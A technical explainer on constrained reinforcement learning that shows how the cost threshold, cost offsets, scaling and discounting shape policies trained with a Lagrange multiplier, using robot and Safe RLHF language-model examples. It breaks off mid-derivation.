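# How the cost threshold and the cost's zero point change policies trained with a Lagrange multiplier

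## Training under a cost threshold with a Lagrange multiplier

In reinforcement learning, a machine-learning system learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score, called the reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second score, the cost, and requires its average to stay at or below a fixed threshold. Researchers use it where performance and safety conflict. A robot may reach its destination sooner by driving through a danger zone, and a chatbot may satisfy some users better by answering questions it ought to decline. A standard training method is to multiply the cost by a weight, subtract the result from the reward, and adjust the weight during training. The weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, a term from optimisation theory.

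### Policies, returns and costs

A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that assigns a probability to each action available to the system in each situation, or state. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward. The expected return, $J_R(\pi)$, is the sum of the rewards over one run of the task (an episode), averaged over many episodes. Many formulations also discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. A cost function also assigns a number to each step, and the expected cost, $J_C(\pi)$, is calculated from these numbers in the same way.

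The states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities together make up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. With cost functions and limits on them it becomes a constrained Markov decision process. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe it as the prevalent formalism in the field. With a single cost, the problem is

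$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d .$$

The cost threshold $d$ is the largest expected cost that the constraint allows; papers also call it the limit or the budget. The feasible set contains all policies that meet the constraint. A policy's slack is $d - J_C(\pi)$, and a policy with negative slack violates the constraint. Because the constraint applies to an average, a feasible policy can still produce single episodes whose cost is far above $d$.

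Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one task, a robot crosses a floor to reach a series of goal positions and earns reward for getting closer to each. Circles on the floor mark hazards. The robot can drive through them, but each time step in a hazard costs 1, and every other step costs 0. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the cost threshold $d$ to 25, so the robot may spend an average of 25 steps per episode in hazards, or 2.5% of the time. A threshold of 0 would require the robot to avoid hazards entirely, while a threshold of 1,000 would let it stay in them for the whole episode.

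*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is the reference case for language models. The policy is the language model, and an episode is one response to one prompt. One network, the reward model, scores how helpful the completed response is, and a second, the cost model, scores how harmful it is. The two scores can conflict sharply. In an example from the paper, a full, well-organised answer to "How to become a serial killer" is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Training aims to find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost stays within the threshold.

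Dai and colleagues first wrote a rule requiring every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost, because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible response. Under the new rule, harmless responses can offset harmful ones. For example, one harmful response with a cost of +6 and two harmless responses with costs of −3 each have an average cost of zero, so together they meet a threshold of zero.

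The robot's cost counts events, so values of 25 and 0 are easy to interpret. The language model's cost is the output of a neural network and has no natural unit, so a threshold of −3 has meaning only relative to that network's scale and zero point.

### The Lagrangian and the training loop

A constraint lets the designer state the acceptable cost directly and leaves the training process to find the penalty weight. The designer could instead choose a fixed weight and train on reward minus weighted cost, but Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can work out before training which weight will give a desired level of safety. Too small a weight gives unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may prevent the agent from learning the task.

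The Lagrangian joins the return and the constraint in one expression:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

Training maximizes $L$ over policies and minimizes it over the multiplier $\lambda$. If a policy violates the constraint, the bracket is positive and raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without limit, so that policy cannot be the solution. If the policy has slack, the bracket is negative, so $L$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0$ and the penalty disappears. At the solution, then, either the multiplier is zero or the expected cost equals $d$ exactly. This reasoning carries over from policies to multipliers and back only under regularity conditions, usually that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the threshold.

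For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, as Kushwaha and colleagues point out, so the best policy maximises the ordinary expected return on a modified reward, $r - \lambda c$. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can do that. The threshold is therefore absent from the policy's own objective and affects the policy only through $\lambda$, which sets the trade-off between return and cost. At $\lambda = 0.5$, avoiding one unit of cost is worthwhile if it loses less than half a unit of return.

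Since nobody knows the right price in advance, training alternates between the policy and the multiplier:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs. The average cost per episode is the estimate of $J_C$.
2. Hold $\lambda$ fixed and update the policy so as to increase $J_R - \lambda J_C$.
3. Update the multiplier by $\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and go back to step 1.

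*Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation of the safe-RL library OmniSafe, gives the multiplier rule in this form. When measured cost exceeds the threshold, $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the excess, and the next policy update weighs cost more heavily. When cost falls below the threshold, $\lambda$ falls and the policy can pursue reward more freely. The floor at zero prevents a negative multiplier, which would reward the policy for incurring cost.

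*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) starts $\lambda$ at 1 and uses $\eta = 0.035$. Suppose $d = 25$ and the robot's episodes have an average cost of 45. With these values, the plain rule raises $\lambda$ to $1 + 0.035 \times (45 - 25) = 1.7$. If the next batch has an average cost of 15, $\lambda$ falls to $1.7 + 0.035 \times (15 - 25) = 1.35$. It stops changing only when the measured cost equals 25, or when $\lambda$ is already zero and the measured cost is below 25.

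*CSPO* (2026) describes the multiplier as accumulating constraint violation over iterations. In theory, the multiplier should change on a slower time scale than the policy, so that the policy has time to adapt to each value of $\lambda$. OmniSafe warns that a large starting value or step size for $\lambda$ can leave the agent with low reward, and that small ones can leave it violating the constraint. Some implementations update the logarithm of $\lambda$, or use PID control, which also reacts to the current violation and its rate of change.

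Step 2 most often updates the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in a single update. PPO combined with the loop above is called PPO-Lagrangian, or PPO-Lag.

### Learned scores and the KL penalty

The robot's simulator supplies its rewards and costs. No such formula exists for helpfulness or harm, so developers of language models learn both from human judgements, usually by way of the Bradley-Terry model. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick one. The model assumes that each response has a score $s$ and that the probability of preferring response $i$ to response $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

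$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}} .$$

Training adjusts the network's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Scores of 2 and 1 give a preference probability of about 0.73, and so do scores of 102 and 101. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that adding the same constant to every score changes no preference probability. In a reward model the constant is harmless, because it raises the expected return of every policy equally. But a cost has to stay below a fixed threshold, so adding a constant to every cost can change which policies meet it.

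A cost model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, which is higher for more harmful responses. Dai and colleagues built theirs from LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, by replacing its last layer with one that has a single output. Their annotators compared pairs of responses for harmfulness and also labelled each response safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. The labels are meant to place zero between the safe responses and the unsafe ones, and this boundary is the model's zero point. Cost models make mistakes, and across three rounds of training, those of Dai and colleagues ordered about three in four test pairs as the annotators had. The $J_C$ that drives the multiplier in a language model is therefore an average of estimated harm, whereas in the robot task it is an average of counted events.

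The KL penalty keeps the trained model close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two are. It is the average, over responses $y$ that the trained model writes to prompts $x$, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. With a weight $\beta$ on this term, the problem becomes

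$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d .$$

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give two reasons for penalising movement away from the reference policy. The penalty preserves the quality of the language, and it guards against over-optimisation, in which the policy finds responses that score well on an imperfect reward model without being any better. Dai and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, to 0.1. Because the penalty also applies when the policy moves away from the reference to lower the cost, meeting the same threshold can reduce the objective slightly if the starting model is mild and much more if it is harmful.

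### The threshold, the offset and their signs

The threshold $d$ and the cost offset $b$ determine where the constraint takes effect. The offset is a constant added to every cost, so a response with cost $c$ receives $c + b$. A designer may add an offset on purpose, or it may arise by error when a learned cost has its zero in the wrong place. For example, a cost model that scores every response one unit too high has an offset of 1, so a response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe scores 1 instead of 0.

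Papers do not agree on signs, and the disagreement can reverse the meaning of a setting. From here on the constraint always reads $J_C \le d$, so raising $d$ loosens it. Ray and colleagues and Spoor and colleagues write it the same way, and Chittepu and colleagues differ only in using the letter $\tau$. Dai and colleagues instead define the constrained quantity as the expected cost plus $d$ and require it to be at most zero:

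$$\mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \mathbb{E}[C] \le -d .$$

The paper's $d$ is an offset in the terms used here, and raising it tightens the constraint. Its training settings list the "threshold (−d)" as 0 for the first round and −3 for the second and third. These $-d$ values are the ones to compare with other papers. In the two later rounds, responses had to average at least three units on the harmless side of zero. Entering $d = 3$ from the paper as the limit in software that enforces $J_C \le d$ would make the constraint six units looser than intended.

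Ray and colleagues describe the threshold as a hyperparameter (a setting fixed before training) that a human selects, and Spoor and colleagues observe that practitioners often set it to an arbitrary value without considering how restrictive it is for the task. An accidental offset is even harder to control because it arises from training the cost model, and people may not notice it. How much a small change in the threshold or offset affects the trained policy depends partly on the return-cost frontier, the curve of the highest return achievable at each level of expected cost. Lowering the threshold slightly removes a lot of return where the curve is steep but only a little where it is flat. For a chatbot, a threshold that is too loose admits harmful answers, and one that is too strict can cause over-refusal, where the chatbot declines requests it could have answered safely.

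## When moving the threshold and shifting the cost are the same change

Suppose a developer adds a constant $b$ to the cost of every response. The average cost of every policy then rises by exactly $b$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[C + b] \le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d - b .$$

The constraint depends only on $d - b$, the threshold minus the offset. A threshold of −3 with no offset, a threshold of 0 with an offset of 3, and a threshold of 7 with an offset of 10 all allow the same policies, so Dai and colleagues could write their threshold as a constant added to the cost.

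Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, rely on the same identity. In their robot and driving tasks, the training method has to learn both the cost and its limit from human judgements, and they set the threshold to 0 "without loss of generality". A run whose true cost equals the unknown limit should then receive a learned cost of 0, so the limit becomes the zero point of the learned cost.

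Some designers add an offset as a safety margin. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) adds two margins to the estimated cost before comparing it with the limit, one for sampling error and one for data that earlier policies have influenced. If the margins came to 3 and the limit was 25, the estimate would have to be 22 or less. Similarly, if a cost model scores every response one unit too high, a threshold of −3 requires a true average of −4 or less.

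### Nested and empty feasible sets

Any policy that meets a low threshold also meets every higher one. Lowering the threshold $d$ can therefore only remove policies from the feasible set, so the best achievable return falls or stays the same.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a full answer with a cost of +4, a cautious answer with a cost of −1, and a refusal with a cost of −5.

- At $d = 0$, the policy may always give the cautious answer. It may also split evenly between the full answer and the refusal, for an average of −0.5.
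- At $d = -3$, both of those policies are infeasible, but an even split between the cautious answer and the refusal still qualifies.
- At $d = -5$, only constant refusal qualifies.
- At $d = -6$, the feasible set is empty.

The feasible set becomes empty when $d$ drops below the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. When $d$ equals that cost, some policy meets the constraint but none has slack, so the usual regularity condition for the Lagrangian method fails. The reward model and the KL penalty don't affect either case, because feasibility depends only on cost.

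An offset also moves this lowest cost. If the cost model scores all three responses two units too high, the refusal scores −3 instead of −5, and no policy can meet a threshold of −4, which would be achievable with correct scores.

### How a constant cancels in the policy update

Algorithms such as PPO judge a response by its advantage, which is the difference between its score and the average score the current policy would get on the same prompt. For the cost,

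$$A_C(x,y) = C(x,y) - V_C(x), \qquad V_C(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[C(x,y')\bigr].$$

Adding $b$ to every cost raises both terms by $b$ and leaves the difference unchanged:

$$\bigl(C(x,y) + b\bigr) - \bigl(V_C(x) + b\bigr) = A_C(x,y).$$

In practice a second network, the critic, estimates $V_C$, and it needs some training before its estimates include the offset. Even without a critic, the constant has no effect on the average update to the policy. That update weights the gradient of each response's log-probability by its cost, and the constant contributes

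$$b \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0 .$$

An offset that the critic has not yet learned adds noise to a response-level update but does not change its average direction. Dai and colleagues instead estimate an advantage for each token (a word or part of a word), and with that method an unlearned offset can also briefly push the policy towards longer or shorter responses.

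Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) needs no critic. It samples several responses to one prompt and subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score. Costs of 2, −1 and −4 have a mean of −1 and differ from it by 3, 0 and −3. Adding 3 to every cost gives 5, 2 and −1, which have a mean of 2 and the same differences from it. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with Lagrange multipliers, but its multiplier update compares the raw average cost with the threshold, so the offset still affects that update.

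The same division holds for the standard method, where $d$ enters only the multiplier update. With an offset, that update becomes

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C + b - d)\bigr).$$

In the earlier robot example, a measured cost of 45 against a threshold of 25 raised $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.7. Adding an offset of 3 to the measured cost would raise it to 1.805 instead, and so would lowering the threshold to 22 with no offset. If these two runs start from the same state and use the same random numbers, their multipliers stay equal at every later update, and so do their policies once the critics account for the offset. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) proposed PID control of the multiplier in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The offset doesn't affect the controller's derivative term, because that term subtracts one measured cost from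 the next.

If $\lambda$ never changes, adding a constant to every cost has no effect on the trained policy. Dai and colleagues trained comparison models with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, so a constant error in the cost model would not have changed what those models learned. Such an error does affect their main method, which updates the logarithm of $\lambda$ in proportion to $\lambda$ times the violation. The step size was 0.04 in the second and third rounds, so with $\lambda$ at 1, scoring every response one unit too high would multiply $\lambda$ by an extra $e^{0.04}$, or about 1.04, at each update.

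### Offsets charged at every step

The identity above assumes one cost per response. If the offset $b$ applies to every step, an episode of $T$ steps includes it $T$ times, and the expected cost becomes $J_C + b\,\mathbb{E}[T]$.

In the 1,000-step robot task, an error of 0.005 per step adds 5 to the cost of every episode. That is a fifth of the budget of 25, so the robot may spend only 20 steps in hazards on average. An error of 0.025 uses up the whole budget. These errors are small beside a hazard cost of 1, so a developer who checked individual steps could easily miss them. The cost function that Li and colleagues learn also scores single steps and adds up the scores, so small errors can accumulate the same way.

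With a fixed episode length, the total offset is still the same for every policy, so it cancels in the policy update. With a variable length, the policy can change the total by ending episodes earlier or later. At $\lambda = 2$ and $b = 0.005$, stopping at step 400 instead of step 1,000 avoids 3 units of cost, which is worth 6 units of return. Even if $\lambda$ is fixed, a positive offset therefore rewards ending early, and a negative one rewards continuing.

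*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn rewards, includes a task that isolates the same effect. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or end the episode early by moving to a third. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that wrongly assigns a negative reward to every state does well in the −1 version, where stopping early is correct, and badly in the +1 version. A positive cost offset acts like that negative reward.

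Episode length also matters when a designer builds the threshold into the cost. In 1,000-step episodes, the designer can replace a limit of 25 with a limit of 0 by subtracting 0.025 from the cost of each step. If episodes vary in length, this limits the rate of hazard steps instead of their number, so the robot can offset more hazard steps by driving safely for longer. Subtracting the full 25 once per episode avoids this problem.

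Dai and colleagues assign the cost model's score to the last token of a response and zero to the others, so an offset in that score is added once, regardless of the response's length. An offset of 0.01 on every token would instead add 3 to the total cost of a 300-token response and 0.5 to that of a 50-token response, so training would favour short responses.

### Offsets that differ between prompts

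A cost model may be too harsh on medical questions and too lenient on financial ones. We can write this offset as $b(x)$, which depends on the prompt but not on the response. It cancels in the advantage because the advantage compares responses to the same prompt. For the same reason, human comparisons between those responses cannot reveal it.

The offset $b(x)$ shifts a constraint on the average cost over all prompts only by its mean. If half the prompts have an offset of +2 and the other half −2, the mean is zero and the feasible set does not change. If the designer instead requires the expected cost on each prompt to be at most 0, the expected cost without the offset must be at most −2 on each prompt in the first half, but can be as high as +2 on each prompt in the second. The model then has to be stricter than intended on the first half and may be harmful on the second.

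Per-prompt limits can also become impossible to meet on individual prompts. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) assumes that every prompt has some response with a cost of exactly zero, which guarantees that a threshold of zero is achievable. If the cost model adds 2 to the cost of every response to a prompt, that response now has a cost of 2, and no policy can meet the limit on that prompt unless another response originally had a cost of −2 or lower.

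An average constraint has a different weakness, because its mean offset depends on the mix of prompts. Dai and colleagues changed their mix at the start of each round and added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. Suppose a cost model scores responses to such prompts 2 units too high and all others correctly. Raising the share of these prompts from 10% to 30% raises the mean offset from 0.2 to 0.6, which tightens the constraint by 0.4 even though $d$ stays the same.

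None of this applies to errors that depend on the response. A cost model that overestimates the cost of long answers, for example, changes the advantages and so changes the policy even at a fixed $\lambda$.

### Rescaled costs

Multiplying the cost by a positive number $k$ changes what a given threshold means. With an offset as well,

$$\mathbb{E}[kC + b] \le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le \frac{d - b}{k}.$$

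If the designer raises the robot's cost from 1 to 10 per hazard step and leaves $d$ at 25, the robot may spend only 2.5 steps in hazards. To restore the old limit, the designer has to raise $d$ to 250. The feasible set is then unchanged, but $\lambda$ has to shrink by a factor of $k = 10$ to give the same penalty, because $\lambda C = (\lambda / k)(kC)$, so a multiplier that settled at 0.5 now settles at 0.05.

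The multiplier's step size needs a larger correction, a factor of $1/k^2$. With the old step size and $k = 10$, the measured violation is ten times as large and each unit of $\lambda$ has ten times the effect, so the penalty on the policy changes 100 times as fast.

Stooke and colleagues tested the counterpart of this rule for rewards, which is that multiplying all rewards by $\rho$ leaves the optimal policy unchanged but multiplies its $\lambda$ by $\rho$. They trained a simulated robot with a cost limit of 25 and with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10, and training differed greatly between the three runs. When they rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, the runs became nearly identical. This rescaling affects only the policy update, so $d$ still has to be in the units of the original cost.

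GRPO also divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. When Girgis and colleagues do this separately for reward and cost, $k$ cancels in the policy update and $\lambda$ no longer has to shrink. The multiplier update still uses raw costs, but in their work each cost is 1 if a violation occurred and 0 otherwise, so a threshold of 0.01 corresponds to a violation rate of 1%.

### Discounted costs

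Lim and Yoo point out that the cost limit has to be on the same scale as the cost estimate, and that many safe-RL tasks state the limit as an undiscounted sum over an episode. A training algorithm that discounts later costs produces much smaller totals. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a conversion for a permitted cost of $r$ per step over $N$ steps:

$$d_\gamma = r\,\frac{1 - \gamma^N}{1 - \gamma}.$$

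A limit of 25 hazard steps in 1,000 gives $r = 0.025$. The discounted limit is about 2.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 15.8 at $\gamma = 0.999$. A developer who compares a cost discounted at 0.99 with the original limit allows roughly 250 hazard steps per episode instead of 25.

The conversion assumes that costs occur evenly through the episode. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 25 hazard steps at the start of the episode have a discounted cost of about 22, while 25 at the very end have a discounted cost of about 0.001. The first policy far exceeds the converted limit of 2.5 and the second is far below it, although both meet the original limit exactly. No single value of $d_\gamma$ reproduces the original feasible set when policies differ in the timing of their costs. Stooke and colleagues avoided the conversion by using undiscounted episode costs for both the constraint and the multiplier update.

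Partial episodes can cause a similar mismatch. Lim and Yoo run many simulations at once and update the policy after short segments, often before any episode has finished. At the permitted rate, a segment of 50 steps would collect a cost of only 1.25, so comparing that directly with the threshold of 25 would make almost any policy look safe. Lim and Yoo start groups of simulations at different points in the episode and combine the segments to estimate the cost of a whole episode.

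## How the best policy and its multiplier change with the threshold

The best achievable return, $R(d)$, never rises as the threshold $d$ falls, and each further unit of tightening reduces it by at least as much as the one before. $R(d)$ is therefore concave, steep at strict thresholds and flatter at loose ones. The return lost per unit of tightening equals the Lagrange multiplier at the solution, $\lambda^*$. A cost offset moves the policy along the same curve.

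### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and leave out the KL penalty for now.

| Response | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −4 |
| Careful answer | 2 | −1 |
| Full answer | 3 | +2 |

Without a constraint, the best policy always gives the full answer. At $d = 0$, the constraint rules that out, and the best policy gives two careful answers for every full answer. Its expected cost is $(-1 - 1 + 2)/3 = 0$ and its return is $(2 + 2 + 3)/3 = 7/3$. Always giving the careful answer earns a return of 2, as does giving two full answers for every refusal.

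The multiplier at this solution is $1/3$, so the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$ is $7/3$ for both the careful and the full answer, and $4/3$ for a refusal. Every mix of the careful and full answers therefore has the same penalised reward, and the threshold determines the proportion of each.

At $d = -3$, always answering carefully exceeds the cost threshold. The best policy refuses two-thirds of the time and answers carefully the rest, for a return of $2/3$. The multiplier $\lambda^* = 2/3$ gives refusals and careful answers the same penalised reward, $8/3$, while the full answer gets $5/3$.

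| $d$ | Best policy | Return | $\lambda^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | always full | 3 | 0 to 1/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 full, 1/3 careful | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/3 full, 2/3 careful | 7/3 | 1/3 |
| −1 | always careful | 2 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| −2 | 2/3 careful, 1/3 refusal | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| −3 | 1/3 careful, 2/3 refusal | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| −4 | always refusal | 0 | 2/3 or more |
| below −4 | none | – | – |

Above $d = 2$, the constraint has no effect and $\lambda^* = 0$. Between $d = 2$ and $d = -1$, each unit of tightening lowers the return by $1/3$, because the policy replaces full answers with careful ones. Below $d = -1$, the policy has to replace careful answers with refusals, and the return falls by $2/3$ per unit. The two straight segments of the return curve meet in a corner at $d = -1$, where any multiplier between $1/3$ and $2/3$ makes the careful answer the best choice.

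If the cost model scores every response 3 units too high, the costs become −1, 2 and 5. Only refusals then have a cost below zero. If the developer sets $d = 0$, the best policy refuses two times in three and answers carefully otherwise, for an average cost of $(-1 - 1 + 2)/3 = 0$. The return and $\lambda^*$ are both $2/3$, as in the row for $d = -3$. With correct scores, the best policy at $d = 0$ would never refuse.

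### Why the curve is concave

A combined policy can toss a fair coin at the start of each episode to choose between the best policies for two thresholds, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and follow the chosen one to the end. Its expected cost is at most $(d_1 + d_2)/2$, and its return is $\bigl(R(d_1) + R(d_2)\bigr)/2$. The best policy for the threshold halfway between has at least this return, so the curve there lies on or above the straight line joining the two points. Biased coins give the same result for the rest of the line between them.

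A coin toss before each episode is an unusual kind of policy, since the agent has to remember the result. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, showed that an ordinary policy can achieve the same return and cost, by rewriting the problem as a linear program. The program's variables are not action probabilities but occupancies. The occupancy $\rho(s,a)$ is the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. In this form the problem is

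$$\max_{\rho \ge 0} \; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le d,$$

together with one equation for each state $s'$, which makes the time spent there match the flow into it:

$$\sum_a \rho(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \rho(s,a).$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ gives the transition probabilities. Return and cost are both linear in $\rho$, and averaging two valid sets of occupancies gives another valid set. Dividing each $\rho(s,a)$ by the total for its state recovers the policy. The threshold appears only on the right-hand side of one inequality, so the linear program's optimal value is a concave, piecewise linear function of the threshold.

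*Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Zadorojniy and Shwartz, 2005) restates Altman's theorems for a finite number of states and actions, a discount factor below 1 and a fixed starting distribution. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) covers countably many states and undiscounted total costs, under conditions that limit those totals.

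### Why the slope equals the multiplier

For any $\lambda \ge 0$, let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies:

$$g(\lambda) = \max_\pi \bigl[J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr].$$

A feasible policy's Lagrangian is at least its return, because the bracket multiplied by $\lambda$ is zero or negative. So $g(\lambda)$ is never below $R(d)$. The optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ minimises $g$, and the duality gap is the difference between that minimum and $R(d)$. In the example at $d = 0$, $g(\lambda)$ is the largest of $4\lambda$, $2 + \lambda$ and $3 - 2\lambda$. Its minimum, at $\lambda = 1/3$, is $7/3$. The best return is also $7/3$, so the gap is zero.

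When the gap is zero, the slope result takes one line. For any policy whose expected cost is at most some other threshold $d'$,

$$J_R(\pi) \le g(\lambda^*) + \lambda^*\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr) \le R(d) + \lambda^*(d' - d).$$

The best return at $d'$ therefore can't lie above a line with slope $\lambda^*$ that passes through the curve at $d$. Where the curve is smooth, this line is its tangent. At a corner, several such lines exist, so some rows of the table list a range of multipliers. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes the multiplier as the sensitivity of the objective to the threshold, and Spoor and colleagues interpret the slope of their measured frontiers as the extra return per unit of allowed cost.

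In reinforcement learning, the duality gap is not obviously zero. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the return is not a concave function of the policy. Averaging the action probabilities of two good policies can give a bad one. For example, a robot may do well by passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, but if it picks a side at random at every step, it may drive back and forth in front of the obstacle.

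Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is nevertheless zero. They assume compact (closed and bounded) sets of states and actions, bounded rewards and costs, a discount factor below 1, and policies that may use any probability distribution over actions. They also assume Slater's condition, which requires that some policy's cost is strictly below the threshold. Their proof averages occupancies instead of action probabilities, as Altman's linear program does, to show that the best return is concave in the threshold. By a standard theorem, concavity and Slater's condition together imply a zero gap.

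A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly, so Paternain and colleagues also bound the loss from using one. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest difference, in any state, between the action probabilities of a policy and those of the network that best imitates it. With one constraint, the optimal value of the network's dual problem falls short of the true optimum by at most

$$(B_R + \lambda_\epsilon B_C)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

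where $B_R$ and $B_C$ are the largest possible reward and cost in one step, and $\lambda_\epsilon$ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly stricter threshold. With $B_R = B_C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, this bound is 0.15 when $\lambda_\epsilon$ is 0.5 and 0.6 when it is 5. A strict threshold can therefore make the limits of the network matter more.

Paternain and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated agent that had to cross a grid by one of two bridges. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the constraint required the agent to avoid with 99% probability. When the researchers solved each policy step exactly, the gap effectively vanished. Coarser policies, which had to treat groups of neighbouring cells alike, left a larger gap, and the agent with the coarsest policy never learned the task. The researchers also concede that many networks in robotics output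 only the mean of an action distribution, and sometimes its variance, which is less than the theorem assumes. Language models assign a probability to every possible next token, so this objection applies less to them.

### Why the best policy has to randomise

The straight segments of the curve depend on policies that mix responses. If the example's policy had to always give the same response, the curve would be a step function, with a return of 2 instead of $7/3$ at $d = 0$ and 0 instead of $2/3$ at $d = -3$. The minimum of $g$ would stay the same, because for every multiplier some single response attains the highest penalised reward. The duality gap would therefore be $1/3$ at $d = 0$ and $2/3$ at $d = -3$.

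For the same reason, training on reward minus $\lambda^*$ times cost is not guaranteed to find the best policy, even when $\lambda^*$ is known. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) stresses this flaw. In the example at $\lambda = 1/3$, always giving the full answer has the same penalised reward as the best mixture, but its cost of 2 violates the threshold. A developer who tries many fixed multipliers will usually find only the corners of the curve. For example, any multiplier strictly between $1/3$ and $2/3$ produces the careful answer every time.

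However, little mixing is needed. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomises. With one constraint and a thousand prompts, the model needs to mix two responses on at most one prompt and can give a fixed response to each of the others. Zadorojniy and Shwartz show that, over a range of thresholds, only the probability in that mixture has to change. The three-response example behaves this way between $d = 2$ and $d = -1$. At the end of the range, the optimal policy starts to mix a different pair of responses.

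When the constraint applies to the average over many prompts, they all share one multiplier. A stricter threshold raises the multiplier, and the first prompts to switch to a safer response are those where avoiding a unit of cost loses the least reward. With many prompts, the curve has many short segments and looks almost smooth.

The best response to one prompt then also depends on how common the other prompts are. Suppose the model sees the three-response prompt and a harmless prompt whose best response always has a cost of −3, and the threshold is 0. If each makes up half of the prompts, the model can give the full answer every time, for an average cost of $(2 - 3)/2 = -0.5$. If the three-response prompt makes up 80%, the expected cost on that prompt must be at most 0.75, so the model has to give the careful answer about 42% of the time. The blog post gives a two-state example in which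 the best constrained policy changes with the probability of starting in each state, whereas without a constraint, one policy is best for every starting distribution.

### How the KL penalty smooths the curve

Language-model training usually includes a KL penalty, which changes the solution from a choice of one or two responses to a distribution over all of them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, and Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, both build on the same formula for the best policy at a given multiplier:

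$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z_\lambda(x)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The normalising factor $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Each $\lambda$ now gives exactly one policy, so the multiplier determines the mixture.

To see how expected cost responds to the multiplier, differentiate the logarithm of this formula:

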